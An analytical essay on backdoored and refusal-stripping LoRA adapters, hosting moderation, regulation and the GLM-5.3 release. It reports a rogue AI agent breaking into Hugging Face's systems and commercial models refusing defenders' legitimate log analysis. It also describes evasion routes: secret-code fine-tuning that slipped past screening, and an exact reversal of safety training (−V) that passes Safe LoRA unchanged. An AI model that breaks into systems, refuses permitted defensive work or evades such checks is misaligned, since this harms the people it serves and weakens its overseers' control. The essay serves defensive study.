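Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to only 20 numbers and still reached 100% accuracy on new adapters for three families of small models. *LoRAScan* (2026) works while the adapter is in use, so it could protect a person who has already downloaded one. It measures how strongly parts of the adapter respond to ordinary prompts, then rejects any later prompt whose response exceeds

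threshold = median + λ × (median distance from the median)

where λ sets how cautious the filter is. The idea is that a trigger produces an unusual spike.

A detector that is highly accurate in the laboratory would still give a host many false alarms. Suppose a site holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of each kind. It would catch 99 backdoored adapters but also flag 999 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged adapters would have a backdoor. A host could reasonably use such a detector to choose files for closer testing, but automatic removal would mostly affect honest uploaders.

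Adapters that look harmless one at a time can be harmful together, as *LoRango* (2026) showed with image generators.

Merging an adapter into a model doesn't necessarily defeat this kind of inspection. If the host knows which model was altered, it can subtract the original weights and recover the change. But most altered models in public repositories are compressed copies, and compression adds rounding errors that would make the recovered change less accurate.

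None of these detectors tests directly for an extremist or malicious outlook. An adapter trained openly on propaganda has no trigger to detect, and Paul's harmful adapters were tested on compliance rather than on the views they expressed unprompted. Asking the model ordinary questions is probably still the better test for open value steering, and a host could run it on the most downloaded files.

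### Checks by fine-tuning services

A company that trains adapters for customers can check more than a host can. It sees the training data, can test the finished adapter before handing it over, and can monitor how people use the model if it stays on the company's servers. OpenAI screened customers' training examples and ran safety tests on finished models.

Screening the training examples has a poor record. Bowen and colleagues' mixed data and the slanted economics answers given to GPT-4.1 both passed screening. Halawi and colleagues (2024) taught GPT-4 to read and write in a secret code, so that neither the training data nor the later conversations looked harmful to a filter. The model then acted on harmful requests 99% of the time.

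Tests of the finished model are harder to evade with innocent-looking training data, but testing only whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss a change in its values. Services could also ask it the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, at little cost.

OpenAI could withdraw a bad model after the test because its customers never received the weights. Thinking Machines lets customers download their adapters, and it can't withdraw an adapter once a customer has downloaded it.

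Safe LoRA, a 2024 method by Hsu and colleagues, repairs an adapter instead of rejecting it. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to get V, the change that safety and chat training made. It then projects the adapter's change, ΔW, onto the directions in V. If the projection is very different from ΔW, the method replaces ΔW with the projection.

For example, suppose safety training changed a layer along only the first of two directions, and an adapter changes the layer by (1, 3). The projection of this change onto the first direction is (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between the change and its projection is 1/√10, or about 0.32, where 1 would mean they point the same way. If the cut-off were 0.5, Safe LoRA would replace (1, 3) with (1, 0) because the cosine is below the cut-off.

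Hsu and colleagues report that a repaired model stayed about as safe as the original even after training on purely harmful data. When the data mixed harmful and honest examples, the model also kept most of what it had learned from the honest ones. This is useful to a business that wants to improve a customer-service bot without losing the model's refusals.

The repair doesn't stop someone who wants the refusals gone, because that person can leave it out. Even if a service applied it to every customer, an adapter that exactly reversed safety training, with a change of −V, would pass through unchanged, because the projection keeps a direction whatever its sign. Ordinary harmful training doesn't produce an exact reversal, which may be why the method did well in the tests.

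### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. It also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' summary of the terms, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, adds that people must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child abuse or pro-terror material. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain by email.

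The rule on hacking depends on what a model is designed for, and removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show that it was designed for hacking. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name showed that it was for offensive hacking. It left up other altered models by the same developer and one by a different developer, who advertised that the model had written working ransomware in tests. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed the first model and not the others, but it did not answer.

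Perhaps nobody had reported the others. But if a host judges a file's purpose mainly by the uploader's description, uploaders can comply most easily by describing less. The file would be just as harmful under a dull name, and harder for researchers to find.

Enforcement looks weaker still for sexual images. In June 2026, the research group AI Forensics examined image-editing apps hosted on Hugging Face. Its report, *Unmoderated by Design*, found that only 3% of the apps it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Because the apps run on its own servers, Hugging Face can't argue that it has lost control of them, as it could with a downloaded file. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site had removed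 some tools after earlier press investigations but still hosted many others.

A partner company scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the result before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Malicious code here means viruses and other programs that could damage the user's computer. A file can pass this scan and still contain an adapter that makes a chatbot act like a fraudster, since the harmful part is only a list of ordinary numbers.

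In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site will stay open to models from every developer. He does not mention altered models, though Nvidia will have more money for moderation than Hugging Face did.

### Gating, labels and provenance records

Short of deleting a file, a host can gate it, so that users must accept conditions or ask for access before they download it. One of the altered GLM-5.3 models that survived in October was behind such a gate. A gate that requires only a click stops almost nobody, but one that records who downloaded the file, or requires the owner's approval, would discourage casual users and give investigators a starting point. Gating works only if other accounts can't post a copy without the gate.

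Labels are the least restrictive measure. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to mark violent or sexual material as not for all audiences, promotes licences that forbid certain uses, and lets anyone flag a model for review. These measures help people avoid material they don't want, but they do less to stop someone who is looking for a harmful model and can use the labels to find one.

A provenance record lists which model a file came from, who changed it and how. If the uploader also signs the file cryptographically, a user can check that nobody has altered it since. Together, these are the most useful protection for people who download a model in good faith, because they make it harder to pass off a slanted copy as the original. They can't show that the signed file is harmless, and few of the uploaders in Lin and colleagues' census provided provenance details.

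Hosts could require such a record for every adapter and lower the search ranking of files that lack one. People could still do research anonymously, and this policy would probably affect what most people download more than deleting a file that others have already copied.

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not the weights are open. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

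A person who modifies a model can become its provider under the law. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

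Adapters come nowhere near this. Training a model takes about six operations per weight per token, so Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Training a LoRA needs about two thirds as much computation per token, or four operations per weight. On 45 million tokens, which is a large set for this purpose, it comes to

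4 × (70 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10⁶) = 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 170,000 times too small to count, and more than 2,600 times too small even under the lowest fixed limit, a third of 10²³. Adapters that remove refusals with a hundred examples are even smaller.

The Commission had a sensible reason for setting a high limit, since thousands of small businesses fine-tune models and few could meet a developer's obligations. But a limit based on computing power doesn't account for how much a modification changes a model's behavior. Under this rule, a company that spends millions teaching a model Estonian could count as a provider, while someone who spends a few dollars making it malicious might not.

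The Act can still apply to someone who deploys a harmful adapter. It separately bans AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. That ban has applied since February 2025 and has no exemption for open-source software. A chatbot that covertly pushed users towards violence might well break it. But an adapter stored in a repository is not obviously a system, and proving that a conversation caused significant harm would be difficult.

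### Britain's offence and American policy

British law targets the tools themselves in one area, the creation of child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating them, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition includes information in electronic form, which fits a LoRA well, and applies regardless of how much computing power the maker used. The Act also provides for authorised testers to check whether models can produce such images, because this testing would otherwise risk breaking the law.

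The offence works because the forbidden purpose is narrow and nobody has a lawful use for the product. Parliament has also passed a law against distributing tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, though Transformer reported in June that it was not yet in force. Neither measure covers an adapter that gives a chatbot extremist views. A similar ban on such adapters would have to distinguish a recruiter's adapter from one that a researcher built to train a detector or a novelist built to write a villain, even though the files might be identical.

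The US federal government has mostly encouraged open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. An export rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more American open models.

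The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies to the images, not to the adapters used to make them.

Attitudes toward regulating open models may be changing now that the models have become good at hacking. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. Any American rule would have limited effect by itself, since roughly half of newly altered models are based on Chinese ones.

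### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It gave selected partners early access and said the most sensitive hacking functions would be open only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

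Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte* (2026) reports that, according to the model's documentation, GLM-5.3's hacking abilities developed faster than expected. It scored 54.4% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Z.ai built both versions on the same base model, and most of the difference came from longer and more varied later training.

The weights became public on August 28, under a licence that lets people run, alter and sell the model. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said that an organisation needs a security review only if its annual revenue is above $10 billion and it wants to offer the model as a service to others. The people most likely to remove the model's refusals therefore need no review, and they would presumably ignore the requirement if it did cover them.

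The delay did little to safeguard the model itself. Anthropic's testers got past the model's refusals in most or all of their attempts, and altered versions appeared online within days. Z.ai can limit functions to verified users on its own service, but anyone who has the weights can use all of the model's capabilities. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modify and use the model.

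The delay makes more sense as a way to give defenders time to repair security flaws before the release, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is short for this work, because many organisations take months to install repairs. Z.ai has published no evidence of how much its partners fixed in that time.

The same logic applies less well to values, because there is no list of flaws in people's political judgement that a partner programme could repair in advance. Staged disclosure of research that could help attackers faces a similar problem. Han and Takahashi asked for staged disclosure, but their safety patch is easy to recompute.

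### The case for holding weights back

The best argument for restraint is that release can't be undone. A company that finds a serious problem in a closed model can change the model that afternoon, but every downloaded copy of an open model keeps the problem, and tools for exploiting it keep improving. Delaying a release by mistake, by comparison, loses some months of benefit.

Removing refusals has become very cheap, so a developer has to assume that anyone with the hardware will be able to use everything the model can do. Developers can also misjudge their own models. The company that trained GLM-5.3, for example, was surprised by its abilities. Before release, testers would have to anticipate better attack methods, better helper software and adapters that don't yet exist.

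According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), many experts favour staged release, in which a model begins closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. Staged release only works if rivals don't release an equally capable model first, which is hard to ensure when Chinese and American companies are competing.

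The argument also covers hosts of altered copies. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering the altered models to everyone is different. The technology ethicist Catherine Flick argues that the possible benefits of such models don't outweigh the risks, according to the summary by 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

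### The case for openness

The strongest argument for open models is that without them, a few companies would decide what capable models say about politics, religion and the companies themselves, and outsiders couldn't inspect those models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such a concentration of power the clearest reason for open models. Steering makes this argument more pressing because a closed developer can use all the modules described here, and xAI's trouble with Grok showed how a few hidden instructions can change what a very large audience reads. With open weights, a suspicious user can at least compare the model with the original, remove a slant or switch to another copy.

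Defenders of openness also ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this the standard for judging open models and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not measured it. For propaganda, the added harm looks small, since the Russian and Iranian operators OpenAI caught did well with ordinary ChatGPT. The case for small added harm is weaker for hacking, because no older open model could do what GLM-5.3 does, and a company can ban hackers from its closed model.

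Lawful need is another consideration, and the best example comes from Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Staff wanted a model to analyse the logs, which contained many real attack commands. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The company turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run inside its own network without sharing the data. According to Baptista and Chen, the intruder was a rogue OpenAI agent, so Hugging Face was blocked from using American models to investigate an attack by an American model.

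This is good evidence that refusals also cause harm. It supports open weights more than it supports removing safeguards, since SiliconANGLE mentions only the ordinary GLM-5.2. Closed developers could also meet part of the need by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models. But a hospital or a small firm is unlikely to have applied before it is attacked, and some organisations can't legally send their logs to another company.

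何 reports that Andrew Arditi wants research into letting users customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits. That might satisfy the novelist and the security team, who need fewer refusals on particular subjects, but it wouldn't restrain a person who prefers to remove all the limits.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about value steering. Holding back the next model could keep a new hacking ability from criminals for a while, but it would do little to prevent value steering, because the open models already in circulation write persuasively enough for that purpose and their owners can attach any adapter.
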